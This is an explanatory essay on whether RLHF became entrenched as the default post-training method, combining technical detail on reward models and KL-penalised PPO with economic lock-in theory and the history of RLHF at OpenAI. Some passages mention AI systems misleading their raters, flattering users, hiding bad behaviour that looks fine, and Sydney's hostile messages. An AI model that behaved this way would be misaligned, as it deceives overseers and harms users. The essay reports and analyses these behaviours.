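# Whether RLHF's early adoption entrenched it as the default alignment method

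## How RLHF works and which of its parts could be entrenched

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce answers that people prefer. People compare answers, a separate model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is then trained to produce answers that the separate model scores highly. OpenAI used RLHF for ChatGPT in November 2022. It soon became the standard way to turn a text predictor into an assistant, although researchers had already described ways it could reward the wrong things.

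RLHF combines several choices that a developer can make separately. A lab can keep the human raters and change the algorithm, or keep the algorithm and have a program do the rating. RLHF's early success could therefore have entrenched some parts of the method even if labs have already dropped others.

### Why a language model needs more than pretraining

A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text, most of it from the web. This trains it to continue text, which is different from answering a question. Nathan Lambert's textbook, the RLHF Book, gives the example of a model that receives the prompt "What is the capital of France?" and adds questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, because it is extending a list of questions. In another example, the base version of Llama 3.1 405B had to complete a sentence about who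 was US president in 2006. It named George W. Bush, then continued with text about an executive order and a convention on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, which had further training, answered in two sentences.

The base model had the right fact, so knowledge was not the problem. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) calls the prediction objective "misaligned" because predicting a web page is a different goal from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Developers also need to select which of the behaviors a model has learned it should produce. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) gives the example of a coding assistant, which should understand common programming mistakes so that it can correct them, but should write code like the rarer good code in its training data. All the training that follows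 pretraining and makes this selection is called post-training.

### The three steps

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI worked out how to apply RLHF to language models in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). Others copied the version that Ouyang and colleagues used for InstructGPT, the direct forerunner of ChatGPT. That version has three steps.

The first step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote examples of good answers, and trained GPT-3 to imitate them on a set of about 13,000 prompts. This teaches the model the form of a question and an answer. But Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) note in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that imitation treats important errors, such as invented facts, the same as unimportant ones, such as a different choice of synonym. It also pushes the model to copy the poor examples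 along with the good ones.

The next part is the reward model, which gives any answer a score that stands in for human preference. For InstructGPT, the contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A contractor who ranks nine answers produces 36 pairwise comparisons from one reading of the prompt. The reward model is a language model with the layer that predicts words replaced by one that outputs a single number.

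Suppose the prompt is "Explain to a seven-year-old why the sky is blue." Answer A says that sunlight contains many colors and that air bounces the blue part around the most. Answer B is a correct paragraph about wavelengths and scattering coefficients. The rater picks A. To learn from such choices, the reward model needs a rule that connects scores to preferences, and the usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model:

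P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B)

Here r_A and r_B are the two scores, and sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) turns any number into a probability. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 73%. Only the difference between the scores matters, so scores of 12 and 11 would also give 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The rule makes the strong assumption that every answer has one underlying strength and that raters' choices are noisy readings of it. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and the formula does not distinguish a careless rater from one with different taste.

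The last step is reinforcement learning, which means training by trial and reward. The language model writes answers to prompts (about 31,000 of them for InstructGPT), the reward model scores each one, and the training algorithm changes the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. This step needs no new human labels. Its objective is to maximize

average reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ starting model)

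The starting model is a frozen copy of the model from the SFT step. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the starting model's. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. A larger β penalizes divergence more heavily.

This objective has an exact solution. For each answer y,

best probability of y = starting probability of y × exp(r(y)/β) ÷ Z

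where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. In words, the ideal result is the starting model reweighted in favor of high-scoring answers. Suppose A and B were the only possible answers and the starting model gave A 20% of the time. With scores of 2 and 1 and β = 1, A rises to 40%. With β = 0.5 it rises to 65%, and with β = 0.1 to more than 99.9%.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as an update of a prior belief, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. They also show that without the penalty, the optimal model puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer, or on several if they tie. This would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, and it would still be bad, because a model that can give only one answer has lost the variety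 it learned in pretraining.

Another reason for the penalty is that reward models are reliable only for answers like those they were trained on. Stiennon and colleagues trained summarizers with different values of β and asked people to compare the summaries with ones written by humans. Light training against the reward model improved the summaries, but heavier training made them worse, and eventually the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with people's preferences.

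### What PPO does

The formula describes the goal of training, but nobody can compute it directly for a real model, because Z is a sum over every possible answer. The first RLHF systems for chat moved toward that goal with an algorithm called Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) had reported tests of PPO on simulated robots and Atari games.

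In each round of PPO, the current model writes a batch of answers. The algorithm estimates how much better or worse each answer turned out than expected, then makes the better ones more likely and the worse ones less likely through several small updates on the same batch. To keep one batch from pulling the model too far, PPO clips the gain. Once an update has changed the probability of a choice by more than a set fraction, typically 20%, moving further in that direction no longer improves the objective. On seven simulated robot tasks, where a random policy scored 0 and the best result 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 with no limit on the updates. RLHF also uses a KL penalty, which restrains the model's total distance from the starting model rather than the size of each step.

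Training with PPO is demanding because it uses four models. Lambert lists them in *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of the same textbook: the model in training, the reward model, the frozen copy, and a value function that supplies the "expected" result. PPO can be replaced by other algorithms, such as REINFORCE and GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which do the same job without the value function.

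### Five components that can come apart

The pipeline has five components that a successor method could keep or drop: judging finished outputs, pairwise comparisons, human raters, a learned reward model, and reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. This list omits SFT because most rival methods also begin with it.

When raters judge finished outputs, they read both explanations of the sky to the end, and the score applies to the whole answer. Nobody marks the word at which the child would stop understanding B. Stiennon and colleagues likewise rewarded only entire summaries. This method is attractive because people can often recognize a good answer more easily than they can write one. However, the training signal covers only what the rater can see in the result, regardless of how the model arrived at it.

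In a pairwise comparison, the rater says which of two answers is better without scoring either. Researchers used this format for practical reasons, because Ziegler and colleagues found that people struggled to give consistent absolute scores and that comparisons were almost as useful as scores in synthetic tests. The reinforcement learning step does not mathematically require pairs, and Stiennon and colleagues listed other kinds of feedback that could train a model, including edits to its answers and explanations of why one answer is better.

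Human raters know that a seven-year-old could follow A and not B, but their own tastes also affect their ratings. Ouyang and colleagues say their procedure fits the model to the preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their contractors and researchers, and not to human values in general. By 2023, the field's terminology already allowed for feedback that didn't come from people. Rafailov and colleagues write of "human (or AI) feedback". With AI feedback, a language model compares the responses, and people may supply only a written rubric.

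The reward model learns from human choices between pairs of answers and can then score answers that nobody has read. In the style experiments of Ziegler and colleagues, 5,000 human choices were enough to train a reward model, which then scored two million answers during reinforcement learning, far more than human raters could have judged. The drawback is that the language model trains on an approximation of human judgment, including the reward model's errors.

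Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty moves A from 20% to 40% in the example. The model writes fresh answers rather than copying A, and those that score well become more likely, within the limits that β sets. Korbak and colleagues argue that the penalty matters more than the reinforcement learning, since reward maximization without it degenerates, while related methods that only minimize a divergence work well. So a method can drop the reinforcement learning loop and still aim at the same optimum.

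A method that drops one of the five looks like this:

| Component | What dropping it means |
|---|---|
| Judging finished outputs | The model learns from text prepared in advance, or from marks on single steps, and no score attaches to its complete answers. |
| Pairwise comparisons | Each answer gets a mark of its own, such as a grade or a pass, with no rival beside it. |
| Human raters | An AI grader or a program supplies the judgments, and people at most write the instructions. |
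| Learned reward model | The judgments train the language model directly, or a fixed check produces the score. |
| Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty | The model trains on a stored set of answers instead of fresh ones; if only the penalty goes, nothing in the objective holds it near its starting point. |

There is good theoretical support for treating these as separate choices. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) gives one objective for both RLHF and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks whether the answer is right. The two differ only in the source of the reward. PPO and GRPO both approximate the shared objective, so a lab can swap one for the other without changing the goal.

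The parts depend on one another. A major reason for the KL penalty is that the reward model is unreliable far from its training data, so the penalty is less necessary when a program can check the answer exactly. The Bradley–Terry formula turns comparisons into scores, so a method whose feedback is already a score doesn't need it. The parts also differ in how hard they are to replace. Switching from PPO to another optimizer is a software change, but replacing human raters requires another source of judgment that is good enough. For the question about the sky, that source would have to be another reader, human or artificial, because no simple program could judge the answers.

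### Two meanings of "RLHF"

In the narrow sense, RLHF means the InstructGPT pipeline, which uses human comparisons to train a reward model and then uses PPO to train the language model against it. People also use the term broadly for almost any training on human judgments. The RLHF Book observes that the term "colloquially has become synonymous with multiple overlapping approaches", and that in early 2023 it covered much of the interest in post-training as a whole. The book now treats RLHF as one part of post-training.

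In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) take a position between these two. They define RLHF as any method that combines collecting human feedback, reward modeling and policy optimization. This definition doesn't require PPO or pairwise comparisons, but it does exclude some methods. They class some of RLHF's flaws as fundamental, meaning that overcoming them would take a method that is "no longer a form of RLHF".

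The definition of RLHF can decide whether it counts as entrenched before anyone looks at the evidence. Under the narrow definition, a lab that only switches from PPO to REINFORCE no longer uses RLHF. The broad definition includes any training shaped by people's preferences, even if the lab has dropped the reward model and the reinforcement learning loop.

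## What technological lock-in is and how to test for it

A technology can be widely used without being locked in. AI labs might keep RLHF because it makes better models than the alternatives do, or because they have built so much around it that switching would cost too much. Economists have argued since the 1980s about how to tell these two explanations apart, mostly using keyboards, railways and nuclear reactors as examples.

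### Arthur's model of two competing technologies

The standard model of lock-in comes from the economist W. Brian Arthur, who developed it in a 1983 working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, and a widely cited 1989 article, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*. In the model, two technologies, A and B, compete to replace an outdated one. Adopters arrive one at a time in random order, and each picks whichever technology is worth more to them at that moment. Half initially prefer A and half prefer B, but each technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it.

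Suppose one kind of adopter values A at 8 and B at 10, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds 0.5 to its value. This person chooses A when

8 + 0.5 × n_A > 10 + 0.5 × n_B

where n_A and n_B are the numbers of earlier adopters. That happens once A leads by more than 4, which is the preference gap (2) divided by the value that each adopter adds (0.5). The other kind of adopter values A at 10 and B at 8, and switches to B once B leads by more than 4.

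At first everyone follows their own taste, so A's lead goes up or down by one with equal probability. It takes 25 adopters on average for one technology to get ahead by 5. Everyone who arrives later chooses that technology, including those who would otherwise have preferred the other. An observer who knew everyone's preferences could predict that one technology would take the whole market, but not which one.

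Stronger preferences change the odds but don't determine the result. If the people who prefer B valued it at 12 instead of 10, they would choose A only if its lead were more than 8. A would still take the market 36% of the time.

Lock-in is also hard to undo in the model because the payment needed to win back people who prefer B grows with A's lead. Paying 1 to anyone who chooses B is enough when A leads by 5, but the payment has to exceed 8 when A leads by 20, so a small subsidy that could have decided the contest early on has no effect later.

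Arthur's result depends on returns to adoption that keep rising. If they level off, both technologies can survive. His model also assumes that adopters choose only once and cannot wait, and that nobody owns either technology or sets its price. AI labs, by contrast, train new models often and can choose again each time. There are also only a few large labs, so one lab's decision can affect which method prevails. The model is therefore more useful for showing how lock-in could work than for judging whether it happened to RLHF.

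Arthur thought the most common real case was simpler than the model. People adopt a technology because it suits the conditions of the time. The conditions then change, but by then users and their equipment have adapted to the technology, and better alternatives cannot get started. Arthur's examples include the programming language FORTRAN and the narrow gauge of British railways. On this account, RLHF could have been the best choice in 2022 and still have become locked in afterward.

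### Where increasing returns come from

One source is learning. People find out how to improve a technology by using it, so the more popular technology improves faster. For RLHF, the lessons would include how strong to make the KL penalty and how to write instructions that raters interpret the same way. Publishing these lessons makes the method more attractive to everyone, whereas labs that keep them secret only become more attached to their own versions.

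A technology has network effects when it is worth more to each user because others use it. A railway benefits from using the same gauge as its neighbors because its trains can run on their tracks. This effect should be weaker for a training method, since a chatbot works equally well whether or not a rival's chatbot was trained the same way. A lab benefits indirectly when others use its method, because it can compare their published results with its own and recruit people who already know the method.

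A technology can remain locked in after all its original parts have worn out, because its parts have to work together. The economic historian Puffert notes that no original equipment from the early nineteenth century is still in use on standard-gauge railways. The gauge survived because railways almost never replace all their track and trains at once, so each new part has to fit the old ones. RLHF also has parts that must fit together, including preference data, reward models, training software and the evaluations labs use to choose between models. A lab that replaces them one at a time has a reason to make each new part compatible with the rest.

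Expectations can strengthen all of these effects. In the 1989 article, Arthur adds that adopters' rational expectations about what others will choose can make lock-in worse. A company will recruit raters to compare answers only if it expects labs to keep buying comparisons, and a student will learn a method if it looks likely to last. These investments then help the method last.

### When lock-in is a mistake

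Arthur used another example to show that the worse technology can win even when all adopters have the same preferences. Technology A is worth 10 to the first adopter and gains 1 for every ten adoptions. Technology B is worth 4 at first but gains 3 for every ten. The first adopter chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the next, so every later adopter chooses A too. After 90 adoptions A is worth 19, while B would have been worth 31 if people had adopted it instead.

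Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, object that this outcome depends on what people know. If adopters know these values and expect a large market, they can see that B will be better and choose it from the start. If nobody knows them, the choice of A is unlucky but was reasonable at the time. Liebowitz and Margolis divide path dependence into three degrees:

| Degree | What happened | Example with the video formats VHS and Beta |
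|---|---|---|
| First | An early choice had lasting effects but did no harm. | The formats were equally good, and VHS happened to win. |
| Second | The choice turned out to be worse, but nobody could have known. | Beta later proved better in ways that early buyers could not foresee. |
| Third | People could have recognized and achieved a better outcome, but did not. | Buyers preferred Beta but did not know that others did too. |

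They argue that only the third degree is a market failure, because the error was avoidable only in that case. They also think it is rare, since anyone who sees that B is better can profit from knowing it. The owner of B could sell it at a loss to early adopters and recover the money from later ones. If no such arrangement is worth its cost, they think switching isn't worth its cost either.

This argument applies only partly to training methods. Researchers have published RLHF and many of its rivals, so a method usually has no owner who could pay others to adopt it. But labs still have a strong reason to look for a better method, because they could use it to build a better product. They have less reason to look for methods that fix flaws customers overlook or even enjoy, such as flattery.

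Paul David, the economist who made the QWERTY keyboard the best-known example of path dependence, replied to such critics in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!* (1999). He mainly argued that path dependence does not require inefficiency. Past events can determine which of several outcomes occurs even if none is clearly best, and the outcome can still matter for other reasons, such as who gains from it. To show path dependence, a historian needs to establish that several workable and stable paths were open, and that something unrelated to the issue now at stake determined which one was taken, though the people who chose it may have had good reasons.

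One critic asked why, if a better keyboard existed, a company with 3,000 typists had not switched to it. David considers this argument circular, because it assumes that markets correct their errors in order to prove that no errors remain. He also thinks it confuses what is profitable for one firm, given what everyone else already uses, with what would have been best for society. Similarly, a lab could be right to keep using RLHF while other labs do, even if all labs would have done better with another method from the start.

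The two sides also disagree about who bears the burden of proof. David argues that once a historian has shown increasing returns, nobody can presume that the market picked the best option, so those who say it did must provide evidence. He also wants to count the total cost of repairs to a flawed system, because each repair may be cheaper than starting again even if together they cost more than a better system would have.

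Liebowitz and Margolis define avoidable error more convincingly than David does, but David is more convincing on what counts as path dependence. The distinction matters for RLHF because researchers had documented some of its faults early. Adopting RLHF despite these faults would be a third-degree error only if a better method was also known.

### Light-water reactors: adoption before a fair comparison

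A light-water reactor uses ordinary water to cool its core and slow the neutrons that sustain the reaction. Other designs use gas, graphite or heavy water. In the first years of civilian nuclear power, gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. Light-water reactors became dominant instead. *Nuclear Power Reactors* (Cowan, 1990) attributes this largely to their early adoption and heavy development, despite their reputation as an inferior technology. The US Navy had developed them for submarines, a purpose that had little to do with the price of electricity on land.

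American utilities then committed to nuclear plants before they had much evidence. *Innovation Pathway Study* (Gillespie, Johnson and colleagues, 2016), a report for the US Department of Energy, describes how General Electric and Westinghouse began offering plants at a fixed price in 1963. They lost heavily on the 14 plants they sold this way, but the low prices encouraged other buyers. By the time the first full-scale commercial plants were running, utilities had ordered another 70 gigawatts of capacity. The utilities consistently underestimated what the plants would cost.

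Gillespie and colleagues nevertheless dispute that a better design lost. They report that light-water reactors were the most economical and reliable in the government's experiments and demonstration plants, and that the government had narrowed the field before commercial competition began. But a design with more engineering behind it would probably do better in a trial even if a rival had more potential. Cowan's position is also hard to confirm, because nobody developed the rival designs as heavily and their potential can only be estimated. The history is good evidence of an early commitment, but much weaker evidence that the commitment was a mistake.

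Comparisons between RLHF and newer training methods can mislead because labs have refined RLHF for years. A newer method may lose to it at first but beat it after equal refinement. Unlike the operator of a nuclear reactor, which runs for decades, a lab can switch methods within months when it trains its next model. If RLHF is locked in, the cause must therefore be something that lasts from one model to the next, such as data, skills or ways of judging quality.

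### Two views of RLHF's standing today

Some recent papers describe RLHF as dominant. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, calls it the foundational technique of current alignment, "used by all of the leading labs". Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, calls it "the current industry standard". Neither is strong evidence about current practice. Caputo wrote the original text in April 2024 and relies on what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google published in 2022 and 2023. In a footnote, Caputo says only that the labs "use or used" RLHF. Spizzirri makes a philosophical argument about fixed specifications of human values and cites no recent training recipe to support the remark about industry.

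Nathan Lambert, who worked on post-training at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), gives RLHF a smaller role. The September 2026 version of his book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides post-training into instruction tuning, preference tuning and RLVR, with RLHF dominant only in preference tuning. In a June 2026 Interconnects podcast, *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, Lambert said that the field took a while to move on from InstructGPT's three steps but had since replaced almost all the original pieces. He said that human preference data was probably still in use, that synthetic data had a larger role, and that reward models were no longer the main target of reinforcement learning.

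Lambert's account is better evidence because it draws on recent technical reports and experience of building models, though the leading closed labs reveal little about their methods. The two views also differ less than they seem to. Caputo counts Constitutional AI, in which an AI makes the comparisons, as a descendant of RLHF, and so finds the RLHF family everywhere, and Lambert does not think that labs have abandoned RLHF. In the chapter *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, he writes that models trained heavily with verifiable rewards "still utilize large amounts of RLHF".

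Even if every lab used RLHF, that would not explain why. Lambert attributes its use mostly to its performance. After ChatGPT, many papers tried to approximate RLHF with limited instruction tuning, but later work repeatedly found that RLHF and related methods were essential for the strongest performance. If that is right, labs kept using RLHF because it performed well.

### Four tests for lock-in

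The economic debate suggests four questions to ask about RLHF:

1. Was its early lead contingent?
2. Did adoption raise the cost of leaving?
3. Was a better alternative available, and did labs pass it over?
4. Did labs leave when a better alternative appeared?

RLHF's early lead was contingent if other methods could have worked at the time and RLHF got ahead for reasons unrelated to how well it aligns models, such as a product launch or the backgrounds of a few researchers. The lead would look less contingent if RLHF had won a fair comparison before labs adopted it, or if no other method had been workable. Even then, lock-in could occur later, as Arthur's account of changing conditions shows.

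Difficulty in switching methods is evidence of lock-in only if it grows because of adoption. In the podcast, Lambert says the team behind Ai2's Olmo 3 model added reasoning to its existing recipe instead of building a new one, partly because the institute's organization had not changed. That kind of inertia within one institution could occur even with a method that nobody else used. Evidence against lock-in of this kind would be that labs can switch with little work, or that the tools and data built for RLHF work equally well for rival methods.

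A method published in 2024 cannot show that labs made an avoidable error in 2022, because the alternative must have been available when they made the choice. It must also have been better after counting the cost of switching, and someone must have known this at the time. Worse performance by rivals, even after similar development, would be evidence against lock-in. Where nobody has made that comparison, David's point about the burden of proof applies to both sides, so the lack of a proven rival does not show that RLHF was the best method.

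The most direct evidence is how labs responded when a better method appeared. Liebowitz and Margolis describe how Sony's Betamax had the American home video market almost to itself for nearly two years, until VHS machines with a longer recording time arrived in 1977 and began outselling it within months. If labs dropped RLHF as quickly once something better was available, that would be strong evidence against lock-in. If they kept using it, the reason could be lock-in, or it could be that the new method was not better for them.

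Lock-in may differ among RLHF's five components. If a lab replaced PPO within months but kept using pairwise comparisons for years, that would count against lock-in of PPO. It would suggest lock-in of pairwise comparisons only if a better source of feedback was available and existing investment in comparisons kept the lab from using it.

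## How RLHF was adopted and whether another method could have won

OpenAI researchers had worked on RLHF for about five years before ChatGPT made it famous. The first test for lock-in is whether another method could have gained this early lead instead. The evidence comes from the history of the method, OpenAI's experiments before it launched ChatGPT, and a few cases in which comparable models were trained differently.

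### From Atari games to chatbots

Training a program on human judgments is an old idea. In TAMER, a 2008 system described in the *RLHF Book*, people scored a program's actions and a reward model learned from the scores. The version that labs adopted comes from a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, and others. People in that study compared short clips of a program playing Atari games, not written answers.

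Christiano had considered using feedback generated by an algorithm, which would have been enough to show that a program could learn from a practical number of judgments. His manager, Dario Amodei, convinced him that real human feedback would be more compelling, so the project used human raters partly to persuade other researchers.

Applying RLHF to language took longer than Christiano had planned. A 2017 prototype used an older type of language model and did not look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving then started a larger team, which completed the 2019 study by Ziegler and colleagues. After Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano took over, and the team published the summarization study by Stiennon and colleagues in 2020. By then, Christiano thought the method was nearly ready for use in products. Ryan Lowe eventually led the work to put it into OpenAI's products, which resulted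 in InstructGPT.

Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, note that raters chose among four answers in the 2019 study but compared two in the 2020 study. They also note that RLHF researchers rarely mention inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from how someone behaves instead of asking what they prefer. They attribute this mainly to the engineering path that led to a stable form of RLHF. If they are right, this possible alternative fell behind without losing a comparison with RLHF, although researchers had not yet scaled it up to open-ended conversation.

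RLHF spread to other labs in 2022. Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees, used it for the assistant that became Claude. DeepMind used it for GopherCite, which supports its answers with citations, and for the dialogue model Sparrow. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT on November 30, it said it had used the same methods as for InstructGPT, with slight differences in data collection. UBS analysts estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January. Meta used RLHF for Llama 2 in 2023 and Llama 3 in 2024, and NVIDIA and Ai2 used it for their Nemotron and Tülu 3 models.

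### What the InstructGPT experiments showed

OpenAI found its contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI, and selected them with a screening test. To evaluate the models, Ouyang and colleagues asked contractors to compare answers to prompts from customers who had contributed no training data. The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model, with 175 billion parameters, to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included carefully chosen examples. They even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. In tasks such as summarization, where the answer should contain only information from the supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

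The contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time, which limits how high these win rates can go. If each contractor picks the more popular answer with the same probability, that probability must be about 84%, so even a model with the better answer to every prompt would win only that share of comparisons. This estimate is rough because people agree more often when one answer is much worse, but it suggests that GPT-3 gave the worse answer to nearly every prompt.

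GPT-3 was a weak baseline because nobody had trained it to follow instructions. FLAN and T0 allowed a stronger comparison. Both are large collections of existing language tasks, such as classification and question answering, with written instructions added. Ouyang and colleagues trained separate copies of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on about a million examples from each collection. They then measured how often contractors preferred the outputs of these models to those of the team's SFT model.

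| Training given to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 | Preferred to the SFT model |
|---|---|
| SFT, then RLHF (InstructGPT) | 73.4% |
| FLAN | 29.8% |
| T0 | 26.8% |

FLAN and T0 probably lost because their data focused on classification and question answering, which made up only about 18% of customer requests. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. The supervised fine-tuning (SFT) model beat FLAN and T0 with about 13,000 prompts, so imitation could work well if the examples resembled real requests.

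InstructGPT's win over the SFT model is the best evidence from before ChatGPT that RLHF had merit. But InstructGPT was trained on contractors' rankings as well as the SFT model's demonstrations. The experiment did not include an SFT model trained on the extra demonstrations that contractors could have written in the time they took to rank outputs. The result therefore shows that adding RLHF to SFT helped, but not that RLHF was the best way to spend the money.

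RLHF needed little computation compared with pretraining. OpenAI measured this in petaflop/s-days, where one is a million billion calculations per second for a day. For the largest model, SFT took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and PPO took 60, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. Türkoğlu (2026) points out in *Large Language Models* that these figures exclude the cost of collecting human labels. Even so, Ouyang and colleagues concluded that investing in alignment was more cost-effective for their customers' tasks than training larger models.

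PPO also lowered the model's scores on some public tests, a loss that Ouyang and colleagues call an alignment tax. They recovered most of it by mixing some ordinary text prediction into the PPO training. They warned that labs might not adopt a method with a high tax. Because RLHF had a low tax and took little compute, it would have appealed to a company with a language model to sell even if the company had first heard of the method that year.

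### Why OpenAI had RLHF ready

Christiano developed RLHF more to align AI than to improve products. He thought the simplest plausible way to align AI was to have people rate a model's actions by how much they expected to like the consequences, and to train the model to take actions they rated highly. He expected this to become a problem as models grew more capable, because people might be unable to judge the consequences, or a model might behave well until it was too late to correct it.

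Christiano was more interested in methods that might solve these problems. In debate, AI systems argue against each other and a person judges. In iterated amplification, a person solves a hard problem with help from AI assistants that work on parts of it, and a model then learns from what they produce together. Both methods require a model to learn from expensive human judgments, so the team needed a working version of RLHF first. Christiano also had to overcome doubts about the basic idea. Before 2017, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought training on such judgments was impractical, and they had little interest in problems that would arise only if it worked.

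The later stages of this research program took longer. Christiano had expected debate and similar methods to give interesting results with models the size of Curie, a mid-sized version of GPT-3, but he later said he had been wrong by about two orders of magnitude. So only the first stage, RLHF, was ready when OpenAI wanted to sell an assistant. RLHF's lead was therefore partly due to chance, because the timing depended on a plan for aligning much more advanced systems.

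Some critics feared that the first stage would hinder the later ones. They argued that RLHF "covers up problems" because it removes behavior that looks bad but leaves bad behavior that looks fine. Developers would then feel safe and stop looking for deeper solutions. Christiano replied that researchers could still train models without RLHF, or train them with a weak overseer and have a stronger one check the results. He thought RLHF made the dangerous failures easier to study, since it gives a model a reason to mislead the person who rates it. He also doubted that seeing the faults would lead anyone to deeper solutions, and expected that without RLHF, developers would patch them in cruder ways or return to RLHF later, when it would be easier to use.

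This is a good answer to the claim that RLHF prevents research on its own failures, but it is less reassuring about what companies will do. If RLHF keeps getting easier and developers turn to it whenever it can fix a visible fault, they have less reason to fund a method that also fixes faults nobody sees. This resembles Arthur's account of how learning by use can entrench a technology.

### Whether other labs would have arrived at RLHF

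In early 2023, two years after leaving OpenAI, Christiano defended his work on RLHF against the charge that it had done more harm than good. Oliver Habryka, who leads the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, disputed his defense because he thought RLHF had made ChatGPT commercially viable and so sped up a dangerous technology. Christiano thought somebody would have used RLHF anyway once it mattered commercially, and that ChatGPT would have had much the same effect without it.

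To support the first point, Christiano cited John Schulman, a reinforcement learning specialist and lead author of the PPO paper, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT. Christiano thought Schulman would have turned to language models after GPT-3 anyway and developed RLHF or something equally good. Habryka did not consider this independent evidence, because Schulman was also motivated by safety and might have dropped the work if someone had argued that it sped up commercialization. Habryka wanted to see RLHF teams at labs with no ties to Christiano. The only other lab he knew of with its own RLHF pipeline was Anthropic, where many of the same people worked.

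Habryka left out DeepMind, but Irving had moved there from OpenAI, so DeepMind was not fully independent either. Smaller projects are better evidence for Christiano's view. Ouyang and colleagues cite studies from 2016 to 2020 that used human feedback as a reward for translation, dialogue and story generation. With so many researchers trying versions of the idea, someone would probably have applied it to chatbots. They would have been less likely to settle on the same combination of comparisons, a separate reward model and PPO, because that combination owed a lot to who worked at OpenAI.

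Christiano and Habryka also disagreed about how much ChatGPT increased investment in AI. Habryka estimated that it added about $10 billion, because it set off a race between Microsoft and Google and raised OpenAI's valuation. He credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact. Christiano called the estimate unreasonable until Habryka explained that he was counting all AI investment in 2023, which he put at $200 billion to $500 billion. Christiano was willing to accept an increase of 2% to 5% on a total that large. All these figures were guesses, and the two still disagreed about how much of ChatGPT's impact was due to RLHF.

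### Whether ChatGPT needed RLHF

Christiano thought ChatGPT succeeded because it was easy to use and available directly to the public, whereas OpenAI had offered earlier models mainly to developers, and because the public had missed much of the progress since GPT-3. He believed that supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect. Habryka replied that such dialogues would have been much harder to produce, and that RLHF gave OpenAI finer control over what the model must not say. He thought the biggest problem with earlier chatbots had been their controversial remarks, while Christiano thought it was that the underlying models were much weaker.

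Two OpenAI models allow a partial comparison of RLHF with imitation. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate human-written answers, along with model-written answers that raters had scored 7 out of 7. It trained text-davinci-003, released two days before ChatGPT, with a reward model and PPO. Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* compared the two. Scale had an interest in the result because it had supplied the human feedback for the newer model, but it reported losses as well as gains.

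With four worked examples in the prompt, the older model classified 250 Yelp reviews more accurately than the newer one, 91.6% to 87.2%. Without examples, the newer model's accuracy was more than 30% higher than the older model's, and about equal to what the older model achieved with examples. The newer model was also much better at rhyme and meter. It was wordier, averaging 42 words when asked to summarize a passage in one sentence, compared with 23 for the older model.

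The improvement on prompts without examples supports Habryka, because most people who use a chatbot ask for what they want without giving examples. But text-davinci-002 was already a product that developers paid for. For much of 2022, until OpenAI described the model's training, many outsiders wrongly believed that it had used RLHF, and some blamed RLHF for traits such as the lack of variety in the model's output. This fits Christiano's view that the difference between the two models was real but modest.

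The test is limited because the newer model may also have had better data. OpenAI said that it generally trained each model on the best data available at the time. Both models also learned from human ratings of finished outputs, so the test compares ways of using those ratings and doesn't show how a chatbot would have done without human raters.

Habryka's other example was Sydney, the code name of the chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in February 2023. Sydney became notorious for hostile and unsettling messages. Fortune (2023) reported that months before the launch, an earlier version had told a user in India, "You are irrelevant and doomed." Habryka argued that Microsoft had used the next best method after RLHF and ended up with a product that was not economically viable.

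This argument relied on a guess about Sydney's training. In *I've been thinking how Sydney can be so different from ChatGPT*, a February 2023 comment, the writer Gwern Branwen suggested that Microsoft had licensed an advanced model from OpenAI without ChatGPT's RLHF and had hurried to launch before Google. Branwen also suggested that OpenAI was unwilling to share its years of user feedback and the data it had paid people to produce.

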